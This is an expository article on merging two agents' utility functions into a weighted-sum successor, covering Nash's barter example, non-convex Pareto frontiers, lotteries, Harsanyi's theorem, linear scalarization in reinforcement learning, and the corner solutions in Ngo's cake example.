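# Merging utility functions when the Pareto frontier is not convex: corner solutions, lotteries and splits

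## What merging two utility functions means

Merging utility functions is a proposed way for two agents with different goals to avoid a fight. An agent's utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The two agents jointly build a new agent, the merged successor, and hand it everything they own. The successor then maximizes a weighted sum of their utility functions. The proposal comes from discussions of how advanced AIs might deal with one another, but the mathematics is older and comes from decision theory and the economics of bargaining.

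Two agents might not both accept a weighted sum of their utility functions as a compromise, because the sum may be largest when one of the two goals gets nothing.

### The 2008 proposal

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) raised the idea in *trade or merge?*, which he posted to the SL4 mailing list on 16 July of that year. He started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but pay agency costs for as long as the merged company exists. Agency costs are the expense of getting managers and staff to act for the owners instead of for themselves.

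Dai argued that two AIs could build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might keep merging voluntarily until a single agent (a "singleton") was left, maximizing a weighted average of all the original utility functions. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might reach nearly the same result by all adopting one combined function, with a trusted third party verifying the change. That process could stall at two groups, since no third party would remain to verify the last change.

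Dai did not say how the AIs would settle on the weights. He added, for "nit-picking decision theorists", that the successor would need combined beliefs as well as combined goals. If both AIs already agree on every probability, only their goals need to be combined.

*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post, gives merging as its example of how AIs might coordinate more easily and at greater scale than humans do. Some readers objected that advanced AIs may have no explicit utility function that anyone could copy into a sum. That is a problem for whoever builds the successor, but it matters less for the theory, which assumes only that each agent's preferences are orderly enough for some utility function to describe them.

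### Expected utility and its scale

Most acts that agents choose have results that depend on chance. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which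 is more than the 4 from taking it, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

Theorists measure those gaps with lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. To place Bangkok between the other two, we find the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok for certain. If that lottery gives Cardiff a 3/4 chance, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok is then 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where they are 1 and 5. Both scales describe her preferences equally well. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *a·u + b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. The scale therefore has no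 natural zero or unit, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when such a scale exists. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not be circular. For any three options it ranks, some lottery between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to it as the middle one. If it likes one option at least as much as another, it must keep that ranking when each is combined in a lottery with the same third option at the same odds. This last condition is called independence, and people often violate it without seeming irrational. An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility.

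### What a weight does and does not mean

A merged successor for parties A and B maximizes

*w*<sub>A</sub>·*U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>·*U*<sub>B</sub>,

where the *U*s are the parties' utilities and the *w*s are the agreed weights. An example from the mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, is small enough to work by hand. Bill and Jack own nine goods between them and have no money. The value of a bundle to either man is the sum of the values of the things in it.

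| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In Nash's example, two men barter. If they instead hand all their goods to a merged successor, it can allocate the goods one at a time, because each man's utilities for them add. Each good goes to the man whose weighted utility for it is larger. With equal weights, Bill gets the ball because his utility for it is 2 and the other man's is 1.

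Tripling every number in Jack's column changes only the unit, so the column still describes the same preferences. But with equal weights, the ball now goes to Jack, 3 against 2. The builders could return it to Bill by dividing Jack's weight by three. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody has fixed both scales. Moving the zero of a scale makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to every outcome's total. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number makes no difference either, so only their ratio matters, and a weighted sum and a weighted average rank the outcomes in the same order.

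The two men's preferences alone can't establish "true" units, in which Bill's 10 is as much satisfaction as Jack's 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers might rank the three cities identically, down to the same 3/4 lottery, even though Cardiff is a dream come true for one and only the least bad option for the other. The men can adopt a convention, for instance that each man's worst outcome counts as 0 and his best as 1, but they have to agree on it, and the same weights would produce a different successor under a different convention.

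Once the scales of the two utility functions are fixed, the ratio of their weights works like an exchange rate. If Jack's weight is 2.5 times Bill's, the successor will take up to 2.5 units of utility from Bill to give Jack one. This does not mean that Jack matters 2.5 times as much morally, nor does it guarantee him a particular share of the goods or a particular chance of getting his way.

### The bargain as a diagram

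We can plot Bill's utility on the horizontal axis and Jack's on the vertical axis. There are 512 ways to divide nine goods between two people, and each gives a pair of utilities, which we plot as a point. These points make up the feasible set, which is all the pairs of utilities that the two parties could bring about together. The point furthest to the right is (34, 0), where Bill has everything, and the highest is (0, 16), where Jack has everything.

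If they make no deal, each man keeps what he has, worth 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack. The dot at (12, 6) is the disagreement point. Between two AIs, it might stand for the expected result of a war. Nash moved the zero of each scale so that this point fell on (0, 0), which is convenient and doesn't change either man's preferences. The units are still arbitrary.

The Pareto frontier consists of the dots from which neither man can gain without the other losing. If Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen and they stop there, Bill ends up with 20 and Jack with 9. Both have gained, but they have not reached the frontier, because another division of their goods gives Bill 26 and Jack 10.

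A deal must also give each party at least what he would have without it. Economists call this the participation constraint, or individual rationality. On the diagram, the deals that both men would accept lie on or above the horizontal line through (12, 6) and on or to the right of the vertical line through it. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, notes that neither Pareto optimality nor individual rationality implies the other. For Bill and Jack, the book-for-pen swap satisfies the participation constraint but is not Pareto optimal, while giving Bill everything is Pareto optimal but leaves Jack worse off than he would be without a deal.

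The table below shows what a merged successor would do at various weights, with Bill's weight fixed at 1 and both utility scales kept as Nash wrote them.

| Jack's weight | What Jack receives | Bill | Jack | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | nothing | 34 | 0 | Jack |
| 0.75 | book | 32 | 4 | Jack |
| 1.5 | book, whip, bat, hat | 26 | 10 | nobody |
| 2.5 | the same and the ball | 24 | 11 | nobody |
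| 3.5 | the same and the knife | 18 | 13 | nobody |
| 5 | everything but the pen | 10 | 15 | Bill |
| 12 | everything | 0 | 16 | Bill |

Any weight on Jack's utility strictly between 1 and 4 yields a successor that both men would accept, and outside that range one of them would refuse. Between 2 and 3, the successor makes the same trade that Nash recommended on other grounds (his solution maximizes the product of the two gains over the disagreement point, here 12 × 5 = 60). The participation constraint therefore limits the weights the parties can agree on, but in this example it leaves them a wide range. The outcome changes in jumps. Raising Jack's weight from 1.5 to 1.9 has no effect, but just past 2 the ball goes to Jack.

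### Convexity, and the question of consent

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A Pareto frontier that bulges outward, away from the origin, bounds a convex set. People call a frontier "not convex" when it has a dent, because the set it bounds is then not convex.

The 512 separate dots are not a convex set either. Nash got convexity by allowing lotteries. If Bill and Jack toss a fair coin between two share-outs, their expected utilities lie halfway along the line joining the two dots, and other odds give the other points on that line. Adding every lottery over the share-outs fills in the gaps and dents, producing the convex hull. Nash accepted that a fair bargain "might consist of an agreement to use a probability method" to decide who gains.

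The assumption is mild for two people with a coin they both trust, but not for a merged successor. The successor maximizes a weighted sum of the two utility functions, and it never needs to randomize to do so. If pursuing one goal gives even a slightly larger sum than any compromise, the successor will pursue that goal, and the party with the other goal can work this out before agreeing to merge.

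Within two months, Dai (2008) described the problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. In his example, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. If they merged into an AI that maximized a weighted sum of their utilities, it would pursue only the goal with the better chance of success. If both AIs knew those chances beforehand, the one whose goal had the worse chance would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that two agents who are rational by the standard theory may be unwilling to merge into a third rational agent, but willing to merge into one that the theory counts as irrational.

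That is a much less comfortable position than his July message suggested. Merging may well take fewer resources than trade, but both sides must consent to it. This requires a choice of weights that gives a successor both would accept, given their goals and what each could expect without a deal. If no such weights exist, they would need some other arrangement, such as drawing lots over which goal the successor receives, dividing the resources between them, or both staying in existence under a treaty.

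## Which outcomes a weighted sum can select

Whether two parties can find weights that suit them both depends largely on the shape of their feasible set. Some efficient outcomes give the largest weighted sum for some choice of weights, but others don't for any choice, so a merged successor will never bring those about.

### Sliding a line outward

Suppose party A's utility is on the horizontal axis, party B's is on the vertical axis, and both weights are positive. The points at which the weighted sum equals 5 form a straight line sloping down to the right, and the points at which it equals 6 form a parallel line further out. The ratio of the weights sets the slope, and a heavier weight on A makes the lines steeper. If one of these lines slides outward without turning, whatever it touches last in the feasible set has the largest weighted sum, so the successor will choose it.

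If both weights are positive, the outcome with the largest weighted sum is efficient, because any feasible outcome that gave one party more and the other no less would have a larger sum. This argument fails if a weight is zero. A successor that gives B's utility no weight is indifferent between (10, 3) and (10, 0), so it might choose (10, 0), which leaves B worse off by 3 without helping A. For this reason, Cordone requires strictly positive weights in *Decision Methods and Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Milan.

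A weighted sum never selects an outcome that lies in a dent in the frontier. At any point on the segment joining two outcomes, the weighted sum is between their two sums, so one of the two outcomes does at least as well. Points below and to the left of the segment do worse still. The selected outcome is therefore always on the outer edge of the convex hull. Efficient outcomes on that edge are called supported, and those behind it are called unsupported.

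Nash's barter example has eleven efficient pairs of utilities, and ten of them are supported. The eleventh gives Bill 20 (the pen, box, toy and ball) and Jack 12 (everything else). Both men would prefer it to no deal. A successor would choose it over the division worth (24, 11) only if Jack's weight were at least four times Bill's, and over (18, 13) only if Jack's weight were at most twice Bill's. No weights meet both conditions, so the successor never selects it by maximizing a weighted sum. The men lose little here, because the successor can still pick a division with similar utilities.

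### A compromise that no weights select

Weighted sums can miss much more when there are few outcomes to choose from. Suppose A and B can bring about only three outcomes with certainty, with utilities (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is efficient, since moving to either of the others lowers someone's utility by 4. If A's weight is *w* and B's is 1 − *w*, the three weighted sums are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. At least one of the first two is always 5 or more, because *w* and 1 − *w* can't both be below a half. No choice of weights therefore selects the compromise.

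If the compromise is (6, 6) instead, it scores 6 at every weight. This is higher than the extremes' scores of 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*) when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. At exactly 0.4 or 0.6, the compromise ties with one of the extremes.

| A's weight | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
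| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

This can prevent the parties from agreeing to merge. Suppose a fight would leave each party with an expected utility of 3. Both would prefer (4, 4), but every successor that maximizes a weighted sum will leave one of them with 0. If the parties know the three outcomes in advance, one of them will refuse to merge, whatever the weights. If (6, 6) were available, equal weights would satisfy both.

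Changing the units of the utilities stretches the diagram and changes the weights at which a supported outcome wins, but it doesn't remove a dent in the frontier, so there are still no weights that select the outcomes inside it.

Cordone gives a similar example of connecting three points with two links, where each link has two kinds of cost. The three possible networks cost (4, 23), (7, 21) and (9, 18), and all three are efficient. No weighted sum selects the middle one. At equal weights the outer two average 13.5 each and the middle one averages 14, and at any other weights one of the outer two beats it by more. Cordone remarks that the middle network may still be a good compromise, and that the share of efficient solutions a weighted sum can select falls as the number of objectives grows. If that carries over to mergers, a successor with many parents would miss a larger share of the possible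 compromises than one with two.

Another method in the same slides, which minimizes one cost while capping the other, does find the middle network. The equivalent for A and B would be to maximize A's utility while requiring that B get at least 3, which selects (4, 4). A successor built that way would not maximize a weighted sum.

### How a coin toss changes the comparison

Suppose A and B toss a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Both prefer the toss to (4, 4), so (4, 4) is no longer efficient once they can use lotteries. If they can use any lottery, every efficient point lies on the outer edge of the convex hull.

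It may seem that a cautious party would rather have 4 for certain than a coin toss between 10 and nothing. But these numbers are utilities, so they already reflect how each party feels about gambles. If A dreaded ending up with nothing, A would rank the compromise above the toss, and its utility on this scale would have to be more than 5. A party for whom it is worth only 4 prefers the toss by definition. (It may well regret the deal once the coin has landed, which is one reason why a lottery needs enforcement.)

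For two parties, any point on the edge of the hull is either a single outcome or a lottery over two outcomes. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the corresponding result for problems in which an agent makes a long series of decisions. If there are *K* objectives, and the overall score improves whenever one objective improves and the rest stay the same, the best policy is a mixture of at most *K* efficient deterministic policies.

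### Harsanyi's theorem

If weighted sums miss some compromises, the parties might prefer a successor with another kind of goal. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 limits this choice. It assumes that each party and the successor satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that the options include lotteries, and that everyone agrees on the odds. If the successor is also indifferent between two options whenever all the parties are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. A successor with another kind of goal would therefore have to violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions or prefer one option to another when all the parties are indifferent between them.

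The proof for two parties is short. The group's agent is indifferent whenever A and B both are, so its utility for an option can depend only on the pair (*U*<sub>A</sub>, *U*<sub>B</sub>). A fair coin toss between two options gives each party a utility halfway between its utilities for those options. Because the agent maximizes expected utility, the same is true of its utility, and other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. The graph of such a function is a tilted plane, so the agent's utility is a weighted sum of *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> plus a constant. Its contours are the parallel lines that we slid across the diagram.

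Indifference alone leaves open whether the weights are positive. A weight could even be negative, so that the successor worked against one of its own parents. A stronger premise, that the agent never ranks one option below another that no party likes better, rules out negative weights. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses yet another version, in which the agent must prefer whatever every party strictly prefers and at least one such unanimous preference exists. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.)

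A successor that doesn't maximize a weighted sum might rank (4, 4) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10). The independence condition would then require it to rank (4, 4) above a coin toss between those two outcomes. But A and B both prefer the toss, so the successor would have to either reject it against both their preferences or give up independence.

The post originally told readers who disliked adding up utilities that they had "better learn to like it". A commenter replied that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can say which premise they reject, and the post's author agreed and edited the text. That seems the right way to read Harsanyi's theorem here. It gives the parties a strong reason to use a weighted sum if they want a successor that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respects their unanimous preferences. It doesn't determine the weights or give either party a reason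 to accept less than it would get by fighting.

The theorem also holds approximately for agents that don't respect unanimity perfectly, as no real agent will. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) relaxes the unanimity condition so that if every party likes *x* at least as much as *y*, the group's agent may still assign *x* a utility up to ε lower than *y*'s. He proves that the agent's utility function then stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum with no negative weights (plus a constant), and that any utility function this close to such a sum satisfies the relaxed condition.

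One of his examples has three prizes. One person wants only the first, and the other is equally happy with the second or third, so both people are indifferent between the second and third. Suppose the group's agent assigns the three prizes utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, so it prefers the third to the second by 0.1. A weighted sum that assigns them 0, 0.95 and 0.95 is within 0.05 of the agent's utility for every prize. If the agent instead values the second prize at 0, every weighted sum is off by at least 0.5 on the second or third prize.

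Nascimento relaxes only the premise about unanimity. His agent still maximizes expected utility, so his result doesn't cover a successor that gives up the independence axiom. Two utility functions that are close can also lead to very different choices. When *w* is a half, (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie, and changing the successor's utilities by a hundredth could determine which party gets everything.

### From an efficient outcome back to its weights

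A second theorem makes an assumption about the available options rather than the successor's preferences. The forum post *A fungibility theorem*, which credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, considers a person torn between several values, such as their family's welfare and the survival of civilization. A policy is a complete plan of action, and each policy yields an expected amount of each value. Assume that for any two policies, and any odds, some third policy yields the corresponding mixture of their expected amounts. The person can easily arrange this by drawing lots between the first two policies today and then following the winner. Then every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the values, with no weight below zero.

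*Proof of fungibility theorem* gives a mostly geometric proof. If *P* is an efficient point of a convex feasible set, the region above and to the right of *P* contains every pair at least as good for both parties. Because *P* is efficient, this region meets the feasible set only at *P*. Both are convex, so a straight line through *P* can separate them. (With more than two parties, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, a hyperplane.) The line can't slope upward, because it would cut into the region, so the weights that match its slope are not negative. No feasible point lies beyond the line, so *P* maximizes the sum with those weights. Without lotteries, the argument fails for (4, 4), because any downward-sloping line through that point leaves (10, 0) or (0, 10) beyond it.

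Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, points out a use for this proof. Given only the outcome a group chose, we can infer each member's weight from the slope of the frontier there. This interprets a choice already made, whereas the builders of a successor need to get from weights to an outcome.

A weighted sum may not single out the outcome its weights were chosen to select, because other outcomes can tie with it. The coin toss worth (5, 5) maximizes the equally weighted sum, but so do (10, 0) and (0, 10), since all three lie on one straight stretch of the frontier. A successor with equal weights therefore has no reason to prefer the coin toss to giving everything to A.

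Dai raised a different objection in the comments on the fungibility post. A rule for joint decisions has to work for whatever options turn up, and a rule that always picks an efficient outcome may need different weights in different situations. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, is an example. Suppose that no deal is worth 0 to each party and that lotteries are allowed. In the first situation, the possible outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). In the second, B gets three times as much utility from the same resources, so the outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 30) and (6, 18). Nash's rule picks (6, 6) in the first and (6, 18) in the second. The first choice needs a weight on A between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second needs one between about 0.67 and 0.82, so no single weight produces both. A successor with equal weights would compromise in the first situation and give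 B everything in the second.

The post's author replied that the parties can treat a plan covering both situations as one policy if they can say how likely each situation is. Suppose the two are equally likely. Using Nash's rule in each gives A an average of 6 and B an average of 12. The parties could instead give A everything in the first situation and, in the second, hold a lottery with a 1/3 chance of (6, 18) and a 2/3 chance of (0, 30). A would still average 6, but B would average 13, so applying Nash's rule case by case is inefficient. The reply is correct that an efficient plan maximizes one fixed weighted sum over the whole range of situations.

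Dai replied that the parties can't work out the weights until they have found the frontier and agreed on a point, by which time they have already made the decision. That may be acceptable for two AIs about to hand over everything they own, since they want an agent that will carry out a bargain they have already struck. A more troubling problem is that the parties have to forecast, before they merge, what situations their successor will face. If they forecast badly, its fixed weights may lead to an outcome that one of them would never have accepted. The fungibility post similarly concedes in an addendum that which weighted sums improve on a person's present policy depends on what that person currently believes.

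### Linear weighting in machine learning

The same geometry arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Designers with several goals often add up the rewards with fixed weights, a practice called linear scalarization. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that scalarization has "fundamental limitations" as a way of finding efficient policies, and presented three test problems with known frontiers.

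Deep Sea Treasure, a small game devised by Vamplew and others, became a standard test. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and looks for one of ten treasures. It loses a point for every step, and the treasures further away are worth more. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original values as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The shortest route to each treasure is efficient, so there are ten efficient policies.

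Most of the treasures lie in a non-convex part of the Pareto frontier. The nearest treasure takes 1 step to reach, the furthest takes 19, and the one worth 24 takes 13. A submarine that went for the furthest treasure two-thirds of the time and the nearest otherwise would also take 13 steps on average, but would collect an average value of 83. Each of the other seven treasures in between is also worth less than a mixture of the nearest and furthest that takes the same average number of steps.

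Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained a standard algorithm on this game with eleven settings of the weights and averaged the results over ten runs. Linear weighting found two of the ten efficient policies, the nearest treasure and the furthest. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of policies instead of adding up the rewards, found nine. This difference hardly shows in a common overall measure, the area of the diagram that a method's solutions match or beat, because linear weighting reached about 97 percent of the maximum with its two policies.

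They also tried Chebyshev weighting, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and so can select policies in the frontier's dents. It kept only three policies, apparently because the algorithm lost others it had found during training. An algorithm can therefore miss efficient policies because it learns poorly, as well as because of the frontier's shape. With linear weighting, though, the shape alone limits the number it can find to two. When researchers changed the treasure values so that the frontier bulged outward, linear weighting could in principle find every efficient policy.

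In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) note that the submarine can occupy only 60 positions, and they doubt that the game represents practical problems well. They also distinguish between users who care about the average over many runs and those who care about a single run. This distinction matters because steps and treasure are not utilities. Somebody who sends the submarine out once might sensibly prefer a certain treasure of 24 to a gamble that averages 83, and that person loses out if a weighted sum cannot select the policies they prefer. A and B lose nothing by replacing (4, 4) with a coin toss they can trust, because their numbers are utilities.

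Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same criticism to language models in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly, and compared fixed weights with a method that raises the rewards whenever training pushes the known frontier outward. Across three learning algorithms and three settings of the weights, the frontier-based method had better average scores on all three goals in four of the nine comparisons. In the other five, it did worse on at least one goal. They report more consistent gains from a second method, which adjusts the weights directly during training.

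Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights fail because the frontier is not convex, but their comparison can't establish this. They also found that some goals are easier to learn than others, so fixed weights may also fail because they waste effort training equally hard on a goal the system has already mastered. *SAW* (2026) reports gains from changing the weights during training and explains them by this difference in learning speed, without referring to the frontier's shape. In an experiment on reducing bias, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared linear weighting with a method that can reach non-convex parts of the frontier. The two methods produced similar frontiers, although linear weighting needed more weight settings to trace its own.

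## Corner solutions when both agents value a resource linearly

Even if the Pareto frontier is convex, a merged successor may be unable to compromise. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an example in 2025. Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so each extra cake is worth as much to them as the one before. They are considering a merged successor that would decide how much cake each of them gets.

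### A straight line in the share

Let *r* be Alice's share of the cake, so that her utility is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is 1 − *w*, the successor maximizes

*w*·*r* + (1 − *w*)·(1 − *r*) = (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)·*r*.

This is a straight line in *r* with slope 2*w* − 1. If *w* is more than a half, the line rises until *r* = 1, so Alice gets everything. If *w* is less than a half, the line falls, so Bob gets everything. If *w* is exactly a half, the line is flat and the successor is indifferent between all divisions. These are the three options in Ngo's example.

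With a weight of 0.51 on Alice, giving her all the cake scores 0.51, a 60/40 division scores 0.502, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.49. The successor chooses the division with the highest score, however small its lead. Lowering Alice's weight to 0.49 reverses the order, so Bob gets all the cake.

Measuring Bob's utility in different units would move the threshold, but the outcome would change just as abruptly there.

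The frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so every division on it is optimal under equal weights, which don't determine which one the successor should choose.

### Bargaining over the weights

Suppose that Alice and Bob will fight over 100 cakes unless they reach an agreement, that the fight would destroy 20 of them, and that Alice has a 60 percent chance of winning the rest. Fighting is worth 48 cakes to Alice and 32 to Bob. Both would gain from a 60/40 division, and both would accept any division that gives Alice 48 to 68 cakes. But if they can bargain only over the weights, they can't agree on any of these divisions, because unequal weights give all the cakes to the person with the larger weight.

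Alice and Bob could choose equal weights and add an instruction to divide the cake 60/40 whenever the successor is indifferent. This works only if the tie is exact. If delivering the cake to Bob loses even a crumb more than delivering it to Alice, the successor gives Alice everything. An instruction strong enough to override that difference would amount to a further goal, so the successor would no longer be maximizing the weighted sum.

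Alice and Bob might instead set the weights using a rule that forum writers have discussed. It rescales each party's utility so that going from no deal to getting everything counts as 1, then adds the two utilities. If Alice owns 51 of the 100 cakes and Bob owns 49, Alice could gain at most 49 cakes and Bob at most 51. Each cake therefore counts for 1/49 if it goes to Alice and 1/51 if it goes to Bob, which is equivalent to weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The successor gives all 100 cakes to Alice, even though the weights match the shares that she and Bob contributed.

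The same rule can make it worth refusing a gift that would make both agents richer. Suppose that before the merger, someone offers Alice 2 more cakes on condition that Bob gets 6 more. If Alice accepted, she would have 53 cakes and Bob would have 55, and the successor would then give all 108 to Bob, so she should refuse.

Whether a party can expect to gain from the rule on average depends on whom it is likely to meet. A defender of the rule argued that a party who doesn't know whom it will meet can expect to gain, since it will sometimes be the stronger one. But if Alice owns 50 cakes and is equally likely to meet someone with 51 or someone with 1, she will end up with either nothing or 51 cakes. Her average is 25.5, about half of what she started with.

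### Ngo's objection

Ngo considers all three options unsatisfactory. Neither Alice nor Bob would agree to a successor that gives the other everything. The indifferent successor might divide the cake in any way, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give one party's cake to the other. Tossing a coin to decide who gets everything would be fair, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out.

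Ngo thinks the example points to a deeper problem, which is that nothing protects Alice's and Bob's separate interests once they have merged. They might want their successor to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their two utilities has no term for fairness. This makes merging risky unless the parties can foresee every situation their successor will face, which Ngo thinks is never possible in practice.

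Maximizing the sum of utilities ignores fairness, but fairness matters less to linear agents than it would to people. Alice and Bob each value half the cake for certain exactly as much as an even chance of getting all of it, so a successor that insisted on an equal split would be protecting them from a risk that neither minds.

### The reply from uncertain costs

One of Ngo's readers made this point in the comments and used it to propose a deal. If Alice's utility really is linear, she should be happy with slightly more than twice as much cake in half of the possible worlds and none in the others. The reader suggested that if Alice and Bob start with equal power and don't yet know whose cake will take fewer resources to provide, they should build the indifferent successor. It would then give everything to the one whose cake turned out to take fewer resources.

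Suppose two agents each own half of one unit of resource. The unit will make 1.2 cakes for one of them and 1 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who can get 1.2. If they split the unit evenly, each gets either 0.6 or 0.5 cakes, for an average of 0.55. If the whole unit goes to the agent who can get more cakes from it, each has an even chance of 1.2 cakes, for an average of 0.60. Before they know who that will be, both expect more cakes from the second arrangement, even though one of them is certain to end up with nothing.

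The exact weights also matter less when one agent gets more utility per unit of resource. When Alice gets more, the successor compares 1.2*w* with 1 − *w*, and when Bob gets more, it compares *w* with 1.2(1 − *w*).

| Alice's weight | Who gets the unit if Alice is cheaper | Who gets it if Bob is cheaper | Alice's expected cakes | Bob's expected cakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.455 | Bob | Bob | 0 | 1.10 |
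| about 0.455 to 0.545 | Alice | Bob | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| above about 0.545 | Alice | Alice | 1.10 | 0 |

Seen in advance, the frontier now has a corner at (0.60, 0.60), which is better for both agents than the even split at (0.55, 0.55). A range of weights selects this corner, so it no longer matters whether Alice's weight is 0.49 or 0.51.

This deal depends on Alice and Bob having equal power. If Alice owned 60 percent of the unit, she could expect 0.66 cakes without a deal and would refuse a deal worth 0.60. The reader proposed negotiating different weights when the parties' positions are unequal, but with only two possible costs, the next outcome in Alice's favor that changing the weights can produce gives Bob nothing.

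Different weights do help if the unit's output can vary more finely. Suppose the unit always makes 1 cake for Bob, but for Alice it might make any amount from 0.5 to 1.5, all equally likely. If Alice owns 60 percent of the unit, she can expect 0.60 cakes without a deal and Bob can expect 0.40. A successor that gives Alice a weight of 0.51 raises these to about 0.66 and 0.46. Any weight from about 0.494 to 0.526 leaves both at least as well off as without a deal. At the top of that range, Alice gets the whole unit 60 percent of the time. The parties can therefore bargain for a roughly 60/40 division of their chances of getting the unit, though one of them still gets all of it each time.

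How precisely they must set the weights depends on how uncertain the resource's yield is. If the unit would make between 0.99 and 1.01 cakes for Alice, then Bob always gets everything when Alice's weight is below about 0.4975, and Alice always gets everything when it is above about 0.5025. As the uncertainty approaches zero, the range between these weights narrows to the single point in Ngo's example.

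At some weights, the successor will give cake to both parties if supplying either one gets harder as the amount grows. For instance, if the first half unit of the resource used for each party makes cakes at a rate of 1.2 per unit, and anything beyond that at only 0.9, the successor splits the unit evenly at any weight on Alice between about 0.43 and 0.57. Alice and Bob still value cake linearly, but the resource that makes it has diminishing returns. Concave utilities, where each extra cake is worth less than the last, could also lead to a split.

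### When the bargaining is less than ideal

Ngo replied that he agreed with all of these points and had phrased his example lazily. He claimed that the arrangement fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Parties would misstate their costs while negotiating, and anyone who learned they would get no cake would want to leave the deal. Outsiders could also manipulate the successor. Ngo sees these problems as signs that expected utility maximization misses something about how groups act, while its defenders see them as practical details.

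Under the rule that gives the cake to whichever party is easier to supply, each party would want to understate how hard it is to supply. He wrote that they would want to overstate it, which might help earlier, if a party could win a higher weight as compensation for being hard to supply. In both cases, the parties can limit the damage by having the successor measure the difficulty for itself after the merger. It can't check the parties' utilities so easily once they have shut down.

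A commenter on another forum post, *Total utilitarianism is fine*, similarly worried that people have a motive to lie about or change their utility functions. The reply was that maximizing a weighted sum describes an outcome, and nobody proposes to reach it by simply asking people for their utilities. Markets, for example, maximize a weighted sum of utilities if competition is perfect, transactions cost nothing and everyone has the same information.

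This is a fair answer to the objection that weighted sums reward lying, but it helps Alice and Bob less than it seems to. If they own 60 and 40 cakes and trade in an ideal market, they will keep what they have. That maximizes the equally weighted sum, but so does every other division. The market outcome is 60/40 because of who owns what, and Alice and Bob give up that ownership when they hand everything to a successor.

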